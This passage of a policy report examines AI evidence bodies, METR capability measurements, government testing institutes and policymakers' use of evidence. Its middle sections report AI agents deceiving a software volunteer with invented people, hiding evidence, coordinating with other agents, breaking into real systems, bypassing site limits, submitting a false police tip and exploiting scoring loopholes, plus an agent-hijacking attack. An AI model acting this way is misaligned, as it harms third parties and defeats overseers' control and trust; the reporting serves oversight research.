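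Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and the member states appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Their job is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus.

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and it will publish regular assessments and thematic briefs as AI develops (United Nations, 2026).

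The UN panel covers a much wider field than the Safety Report now does. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, and that chatbots that agree with their users had been linked to deaths. It also reported that developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel took this as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

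Its main complaint about the most capable models was how they are measured. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one. The best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

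The panel wrote that in a field moving this fast "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". How much revision is needed depends on how fast the facts change.

### How fast a figure goes out of date

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The slower rate matches METR's (2026) figure of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

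If the doubling time is *d* months, a figure that is *t* months old is too low by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

By early December 2026 the half-hour figure was ten months old. If the trend continued, the length of the tasks agents could complete would have grown by a factor of 2^(10/7), or 2.7, with a doubling time of seven months, and 2^(10/4), or 5.7, with a doubling time of four months. That would have raised the half hour to between 81 minutes and 2 hours 50 minutes.

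| Age of the figure | Too low by a factor of | What "half an hour" should have become |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 to 1.7 | 40 to 50 minutes |
| 6 months | 1.8 to 2.8 | 54 to 85 minutes |
| 10 months | 2.7 to 5.7 | 81 to 170 minutes |
| 12 months | 3.3 to 8 | 98 to 240 minutes |

A yearly report can be wrong by a factor of eight by the time the next one appears. Publishing twice as often reduces the largest error to its square root, so a half-yearly report can be wrong by a factor of less than three. On the climate panel's timetable, a six-year-old figure would be more than a thousand times too low, even at the slower growth rate.

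An out-of-date figure for something that is growing always understates it, so an old report tends to reassure readers. This happens because time passes, even if the writers are not timid in the way climate scientists may have been about ice.

### The figure was probably old when it appeared

The calculation assumes that half an hour was right on the day of publication, which is doubtful. It uses a measure called the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, judged by how long a human expert needs, that a model should complete with a given rate of success. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

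"Reliably" probably means a success rate of about 80%. In mid-January 2026, METR's longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that 80% horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than 50% ones, which would give 30 to 75 minutes, with half an hour at the bottom of the range.

Metavert also summarises a METR risk report that covers the four weeks from 16 February 2026. It put the 80% horizon of the best public models at about an hour and a half (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). Companies' internal models were probably at three to four hours. Within weeks of the Safety Report's publication, its figure was already about three times too low for public models. On the slower trend, that gap would have taken eleven months to develop.

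The main reason was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. Something similar had happened to the first edition, when OpenAI announced o3 after the writers had finished.

Specialists underestimated AI progress too. On 14 January the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) called that forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the evidence was noisy. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was barely above the previous model's estimate.

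Starting from an hour and a half in mid-March, the same doubling times would give an 80% horizon of 3.5 to 6.5 hours by the end of November, 7 to 13 times the figure in the Safety Report. This is a projection, and not all the measurements published that autumn matched it.

### What people measured in late 2026

On 18 November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents were speeding up its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind. Three days later the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, with what the benchmarks implied. Naam used the best models' scores on a general index of benchmarks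 to estimate that their time horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work at 80% success and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

| Source of the estimate | What it measured | 80% horizon | Compared with half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February–March 2026 | Public models on test tasks | About 1.5 hours | 3 times |
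| METR, February–March 2026 | Companies' internal models, judged likely | 3 to 4 hours | 6 to 8 times |
| Naam, for September 2026 | Projection from general benchmarks | 26.7 hours | 53 times |
| OpenAI's data, from Naam's ratio | Real work inside the company | About 12 minutes | 0.4 times |
| Google's data, from Naam's ratio | Real work inside the company | About 9 minutes | 0.3 times |

So a minister checking the half-hour figure in December could have found good reasons to think it was 50 times too low or three times too high.

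Some of this disagreement comes from how task durations are measured. METR times experts who are new to a project, and it says its durations probably overstate how long someone who knew the background would need. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 12 minutes might take a newcomer much longer. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results a computer can check, while real work is messier. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

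Naam concluded that the charts were badly misleading about both present ability and growth. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers some independent support for this conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, although two of them led its general index of AI ability. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published the same sort of detail.

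Which measurement is more useful depends on the question. Somebody using an agent to break into computers can choose tasks that suit it, try many times and see at once whether an attempt has worked, so the benchmark figure is probably the better guide to that danger. The figures from inside companies are more useful to a labour minister asking how soon agents will replace junior programmers. A single number for "what AI can do" will mislead either that minister or one concerned with security, but a central body could print both figures and explain the difference.

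The same growth factor can also mean more or less progress, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The rise that the Safety Report described, from under ten minutes to half an hour, was entirely within the easier range, so the later rise to an hour and a half was the bigger advance.

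### Would faster publishing help?

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more dependable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow.

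With a doubling time of four to seven months, a published figure becomes 2.3 times too low in about five to eight months. The report's age probably matters less than the uncertainty in the measurement until then, and more afterwards. A yearly edition is therefore somewhat too slow for this sort of evidence, and monthly bulletins would mostly report noise.

The Safety Report's two key updates in autumn 2025 suggest that a central body can publish between editions. It could promise an update whenever one of its main figures doubled, which at these rates would mean two or three a year. That would leave less time for review. Few of the second edition's hundred or more experts could do the same work every four months, so a short update would probably have to rely on a handful of people and cover a narrower set of claims.

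An easier improvement is to print the date of the measurement and the growth rate beside the figure. A reader in December 2026 could have done the calculation above if the report had printed "about half an hour in late 2025, and doubling every four to seven months." The estimate would still have missed the jump that came with Opus 4.6, but by a factor of about three instead of ten.

Some findings in the reports age more slowly. Companies still control most of the evidence about their own models, and it is still difficult to test a model that recognises tests. A minister could safely rely on a year-old account of either problem. A yearly report suits strategic warnings like these, but it is a poor source for a decision that depends on what the newest model can do, such as whether to allow its release.

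Even an organisation that publishes continuously can fall behind, because its tests can become too limited to measure new models reliably. METR updates its time horizon page whenever it has new results, and a full measurement typically takes one to two weeks. In May 2026 it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The page also listed three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without estimates. In January METR had disclosed that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated how long the others would take. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers also judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, with agents sometimes exploiting loopholes in the scoring.

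As Kinniment and colleagues warned in November, such abilities are getting harder to measure, and a central body that only combines published results can't fix that. Even if it published a new edition every month, it would have no better evidence to include unless someone funded longer and more realistic tests.

### How the panel handles disagreement

A week after the UN panel's report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown it was independent of either governments or industry. They did not accuse the panel of having been captured or doubt its members' integrity.

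Their best point is about disagreement. The panel's mandate is to record where scientists disagree, yet its report presents "a broad consensus" and says that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". One advantage of this rule is that a single member out of 40 can't hold up a sentence, whereas a single government can at the climate panel. But readers can't tell which points members doubted, how many doubted them or why. When the State Department disagreed about Iraq's aluminium tubes, the president's one-page summary at least named the department and gave its view.

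The rule may also make members less willing to press an objection, since they can let a claim they think is wrong pass without being held to it. Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel should set out competing views where there is no consensus, label its confidence in each finding, and publish how it reaches decisions when members disagree. The climate panel already grades its confidence in its findings. The UN panel did report disagreement between studies, such as the conflicting American and Danish evidence on jobs, but it left out disagreement between its own members.

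The Safety Report has a milder form of the same problem. Its writers share control of the content and Bengio is responsible for it, but the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any individual contributor. The first edition did, however, report several disagreements.

Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that they trace to technology wealth) but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. By comparison, they wrote, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the climate panel has a committee that reviews them in confidence. They wanted full publication, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that no single donor could tie to a particular report.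 These requests are easy to meet, and a body that warns about the concentration of power in a few firms has little reason to refuse them.

Some of Tucker and colleagues' other criticisms are weaker. They thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The panel's report says that the members "exercised full discretion" over its content, though that statement doesn't cover who chose the topics or the date. They also warned that by calling existing rules inadequate, the panel might encourage governments to intervene arbitrarily. Their example was an American order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days. The order illustrates the danger, but the panel can't have caused it, because its report came later.

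They also objected that the panel warned against relying on developers' evidence and then relied on it, for example by citing the four-to-seven-month doubling time. This is partly fair. METR chooses its own tasks and pays its own human testers, so companies are not reporting these measurements about themselves, but it needs their cooperation to study unreleased models. Developers' evidence is also not always exaggerated, since the figures from OpenAI and Google suggested that agents could do less than the benchmarks implied.

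### Two reports and one chair

A minister who finds the same warning in both reports has more reason to believe it than if it appeared in only one, but not much more if the two groups were likely to make the same mistakes.

At least three of the UN panel's 40 members also work on the Safety Report, and the advisers whom governments nominated to the Safety Report may include others. The overlap is small, but it includes Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel. The other two, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Tucker and colleagues observed that the UN report's emphasis on the most capable models and on catastrophe resembled the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

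The panel is more than a copy because any of its other 37 members, who include researchers from China, Russia and the United States, could have objected to a claim about dangerous models that looked wrong. But the panel did not publish its disagreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected, which makes the members' agreement weaker evidence.

The two reports also share sources, which probably matters more than sharing people. Both rely on measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, cite the gold medals that AI systems won at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and depend on companies for much of their information about unreleased models. Both call the government's difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Under the formula for pooled reports, two reports are worth about 1.5 independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.3, and about 1.2 if they correlate at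 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 seems the better guess for the dangers of the most capable models.

The Safety Report has dropped privacy, bias and the environment, so of the two, only the UN panel looks closely at those subjects. This division of labour saves effort and widens coverage, but it leaves ministers without a second international opinion to check the panel's against.

If the panel's members wrote down their own estimates before they saw a draft, the panel could publish the spread of answers along with the agreed text. For example, if 35 members gave similar answers on how likely the best public model is to help a novice make a biological weapon, and five thought the danger far greater, governments would learn of that disagreement, which a broad consensus hides.

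Using different evidence would help even more than involving different people. In November 2026, the most useful challenge to the half-hour figure came from OpenAI's records of its own work and Epoch's trials with its own tasks, because neither reused METR's tests. Epoch could run its trials on models that anyone can buy, but OpenAI's records became public only because the company chose to publish them.

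## Can a central body see what AI companies know? Government testing institutes

If OpenAI had not published its records of coding agents at work, neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the UN panel could have used them. Some governments therefore test AI models themselves, sometimes before release. In most cases the companies still decide how much the testers see.

### Who may look, and by what right

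Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a task force that the government created in 2023 with £100 million. No statute gave the institute a right to test anything, so it depends on agreements with developers. These agreements can give it much more access than ordinary customers have. AISI's *Incident Report*, about an accident during its own testing in July 2026, explains that as a trusted partner the institute can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so its testers can find out what a model is able to do.

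The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on agreements. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, a small fraction of Britain's initial funding. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a news release from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, and developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

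A month later President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day window for the government to examine powerful new models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August officials settled the testing framework, which covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

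The European Union has a legal right to demand evidence from AI companies. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The Office can also demand documents and test a model. A company that refuses may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so the Office has less power over a model that a company keeps for its own research.

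An international network has linked the institutes since November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint trials, but the network has no right of its own to see any model.

| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office and its panel | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision; agreements with developers | Agreements; a voluntary framework under the 2026 order | AI Act of 2024 | Agreement among members |
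| Money and staff | £100 million at the start; more than 100 technical staff by 2025 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | More than 140 staff planned in 2024; up to 60 outside experts on the panel | Members' own staff |
| What it tests, and when | Leading models, some before release and some with filters off | Models of companies that sign, before and after release; open models | General-purpose models, mainly once they are on the EU market | Models that members choose for joint trials |
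| What it publishes | Trends reports, some test results, incident notices | Some test results; the 2026 framework is secret | Must protect trade secrets; no duty to publish alerts | Findings on testing methods |
| Who hears an alarm | Ministers | The Commerce Secretary | The European Commission | Its members |

### From "safety" to "security"

Both national institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. That February, the British government replaced the word with "security" and told the institute to focus on crime and national security and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the center's name and told it to focus on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. The center also renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI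 Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The narrower job gives companies a reason to let the testers in, because governments have secret knowledge about hacking and weapons that companies lack. But a minister worried about lost jobs, or about chatbots that harm vulnerable users, has no tester with inside access and must rely on published studies.

The two subjects are hard to separate in practice. AISI's accident in July began as a hacking test and produced evidence that a model would deceive real people to finish its task.

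### How the EU's qualified alert works

The experts on the EU's scientific panel must be independent of AI developers. Article 90 of the AI Act lets them send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that gives reasons. The procedure has five steps.

1. The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model is powerful enough for the Act's strictest category. If the members need more information, they can ask the Commission to request it from the developer.
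2. The panel writes the alert, naming a contact at the developer and setting out the facts and its reasons. It may include evidence that its members gathered themselves.
3. The AI Office informs the European AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, and the Commission decides whether to investigate.
4. Investigators can demand documents and test the model, and can ask for access to its source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts to help, including members of the panel.
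5. If the investigators find a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion to issue an alert, which suits a field where proof may come too late. The Commission "may" act on an alert but doesn't have to, so first the panel reviews a warning, then the Commission does. An alert is still harder to overlook than a paragraph in a yearly report, because it concerns a particular model and goes to an office with the power to investigate it.

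Under the Act's timetable, Article 90 began to apply on 2 August 2026, so by early December the panel had held this power for only four months. The Act does not require anyone to announce an alert, so the public cannot be sure whether the panel has issued one. Confidentiality makes it easier for the panel to use a company's private documents, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the Commission has ignored a warning.

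### What testers learned before the public did

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf. American testers at CAISI had early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and they continued testing after the launch. They found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker could combine these with a trick that hijacked the agent to take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. The testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them and described the episode publicly in September.

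A year later, an accident during AISI's testing revealed behaviour the testers had not been looking for. They ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times across seven models, with the filters off and internet access available. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

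In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's volunteers into approving it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code.

AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when they noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. The public heard on 4 August, the date given in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A government institute therefore knew something about two leading models a week before the public did.

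The finding has two limitations. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the rules. AISI also could not tell to what extent the agents understood that the people were real.

But the test showed behaviour that was missing from the developer's own evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other occasions on which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and reports that no model in those cases tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. In AISI's test, an agent running on Anthropic's model tried to hide evidence. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Anthropic's statement was about its own four cases, and the company planned to study AISI's separately. A minister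 who had read only the company's assessment would have thought the models' behaviour less serious.

Anthropic had also written to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests. It later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that the company could have handled this better. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, but Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Members of Congress had no testers of their own who could have run that check before the letter arrived.

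### How private evidence changed METR's judgement

METR published its first review of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October. The review covered Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the company's report.

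Examples that were not in the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. That reason will stop holding as the models improve.

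METR also received extensive data from inside the company for the work it published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research.

In both reviews, the private evidence left METR more worried than the company's public account would have, but it did not overturn the conclusion that the risk was low. Two reviews of one company do not establish a pattern, but any company has good reasons to hold back its most revealing examples.

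Besides having access to secrets, a reviewer can judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In May, METR had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and questions.

The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it drew on | The companies' control |
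|---|---|---|
| Pilot study, February to March | Access that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave voluntarily | A company could leave without the public knowing |
| Review of 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the text, but did neither |
| Reviews of 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact private information, and removed most of what METR found most informative in its main assessment |

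The reviewers with the widest access left the most evidence out of their published work, as one would expect, because they had seen more secrets. METR partly made up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government institute with the same access could also have briefed ministers privately on the evidence it could not publish.

Access has grown. From 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and had company computers and a place to work. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. But METR still depends on AI companies for access to models and the computing credits to run them.

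### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, during an internal test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form as if it might have information about a real killing. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

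Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported that Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirmed. The police called the delay unacceptable. On 9 October, Anthropic published a wider account of unintended actions by its models.

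The case helps show how much a central body could speed up such warnings. The police waited 81 days, and nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for the first 72. A law requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have shortened the wait only to 75 days. Better monitoring inside the company would have saved much more time.

| Incident | When it happened | When the testers found it | When the public heard |
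|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |
| Actions against real people in AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

A request from METR for transcripts helped uncover the oldest of these incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three break-ins in July. In August, while assembling the transcripts for METR, it found a set that its search had missed, and one of them showed a fourth break-in. This discovery prompted the company to scan about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found nothing else as severe.

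Victims are an unreliable source of warnings too. According to Fortune (2026), when Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, it said that none of the affected organisations had noticed before it told them. A summary in September put the number that had not noticed at two of the three. In one case a malicious software package had reached 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. A central database that waited for victims to report incidents would have missed most or all of these break-ins.

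Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on the pages they could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the effects minimal and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

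The company briefed the White House and notified each agency but did not publish the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check whether the effects were minimal. A central body with a right to the names could ask each agency what it had seen.

### When companies can say no

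Apart from the EU's, most of this access is voluntary, and a company can withdraw it. A company could drop out of METR's pilot study without anybody announcing it, so outsiders could not have told a firm that left from one that never joined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies. If the firms with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, the remaining ones will make the industry look safer than it is.

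Companies have reasons to cooperate. A government's approval reassures customers, and a firm that refuses may fear a compulsory scheme. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, even treats the American framework as a licence in practice. Washington can compel companies, as it did in June when it made Anthropic switch off two models. The new American task force on AI also plans a system for companies to report to it.

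But a voluntary scheme is hard to judge when its rules are secret. Conner pointed out in October that nobody outside could say which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that people can verify. The same objection applies to assurances from both companies and government institutes.

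Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer matters a lot to Britain, because its institute's most revealing tests have used American models on special terms. If the US restricted sharing, AISI could still test open models and anything on public sale, but it might lose early access and the unfiltered versions. The EU would be better placed, because a company that wants to sell its model in Europe can't refuse the AI Office as easily as it could refuse Britain.

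## Do decision-makers act on what a central body tells them?

A regulator can read a company's evidence and believe it, yet still leave the model on sale. Dahl's work on surprise attacks suggested that officials act on a warning only if it is precise and they are receptive to it. But Dahl studied past events, so he could not warn some officials but not others and compare what they did. Other researchers have run such comparisons on less dramatic subjects.

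### Mayors, city halls and climate negotiators

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues describe two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies evaluating public programmes, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings.

The other experiment measured whether mayors acted on evidence. The researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a simple policy that other studies had found effective. More than a year later, they checked which municipalities were sending the letters. Attending the session raised the share by 10 percentage points, from roughly 30% to 40%, so most of those who attended still did not send them. Reminder letters cost little and bring in money, whereas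 a minister who blocks the release of an AI model upsets a large company and gains nothing visible. Ten points is therefore probably a generous estimate of what a good briefing on AI would achieve.

The mayors were hearing about research done elsewhere, but American cities have also often failed to act on experiments they ran themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with a specialist unit, usually to test new wording for a message to residents. The cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. The strongest predictor was whether the city already sent that kind of message. Cities that did adopted the new wording about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in eight when the trial had required a new message.

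Cities were not randomly assigned to change an old letter or write a new one, so other differences between the trials may explain part of this gap. Inertia is still the most likely explanation, since the cities were going to send the old letter anyway. Similarly, officials should be more likely to act on a finding about an AI model's hacking skills if it arrives during a review they already carry out before each release than if they must first create a way to respond.

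The study closest to the work of an international panel took place at the 2015 Paris climate summit. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, asked more than 200 policymakers and negotiators how much they expected the world to warm by 2100. They then showed each person a summary of the climate models' forecasts, in one of three randomly chosen formats, and asked again. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier opinions. They moved further towards the forecasts if they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range. European business students, who started with similar opinions, moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, and the format made no difference to them.

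Some of the policymakers' caution may have been reasonable, since a negotiator who had read the climate panel's reports should not have counted the same evidence twice. The study also measured beliefs rather than votes. But it gives the UN's AI panel a practical reason to publish its members' separate estimates, since the panel's readers seem to be the people who respond to that format.

Legislators have taken part in a similar test on AI. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Each email contained a story, expert information or a neutral message. Stories and expert information both drew more interest than the neutral message, and stories did at least as well as expert information. The study measured interest by clicks on links, which may not lead to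 legislation. Still, a single incident such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police may get as much attention as a synthesis that took a hundred experts a year.

### From the Safety Report to the statute book

Researchers can't run an experiment that gives the *International AI Safety Report* to some governments and withholds it from others, so they have to trace its influence from one document to the next. The best example is in California. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 for lack of evidence, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report took its account of AI's abilities largely from the *International AI Safety Report*. That September, Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, which his office presented as a response to the experts' recommendations. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the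 state, and it protects whistleblowers.

This is about as direct a route as a central evidence body could have, yet its influence on the law is still hard to measure. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and would probably have tried again without any report. The evidence seems to have changed the kind of law that Newsom would accept. SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions, while SB 53 mostly makes them disclose information, which is the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues think a government should adopt while its evidence is thin.

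In Europe, the report's influence came through Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Bengio brought the evidence to that work, but nobody can separate the report's effect on the code from his own. In Asia, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that it builds on the report. It lists research priorities, so it binds no government.

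Politicians' speeches are less encouraging. At the Paris summit in February 2025, just after the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

There is little evidence of the report's influence on decisions, partly because the report makes no recommendations. A minister can use its facts to support several different policies and has no need to mention it. Leaving out recommendations helped the report win the backing of governments that disagree about policy, but it also means the report's influence will always be hard to trace.

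### Two American refusals

The United States backed the 2025 edition, which carried the Commerce Department's name, but not the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed this and said that American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. It isn't clear whether they objected to the content. The administration had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so it may have been leaving international arrangements in general.

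Also in February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still sit on the panel because members serve as individuals.

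The panel had not yet published anything, so Washington was objecting to who would be speaking. Better evidence, a clearer summary or a faster timetable could not have met that objection. The objection also came from the government with the most power over AI developers, since several of the leading companies are American. The other 117 votes can't make up for that, because the Danish or Kenyan government may well read the panel's report with care but cannot tell a company in San Francisco to withdraw a model.

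### The evidence behind the June directive

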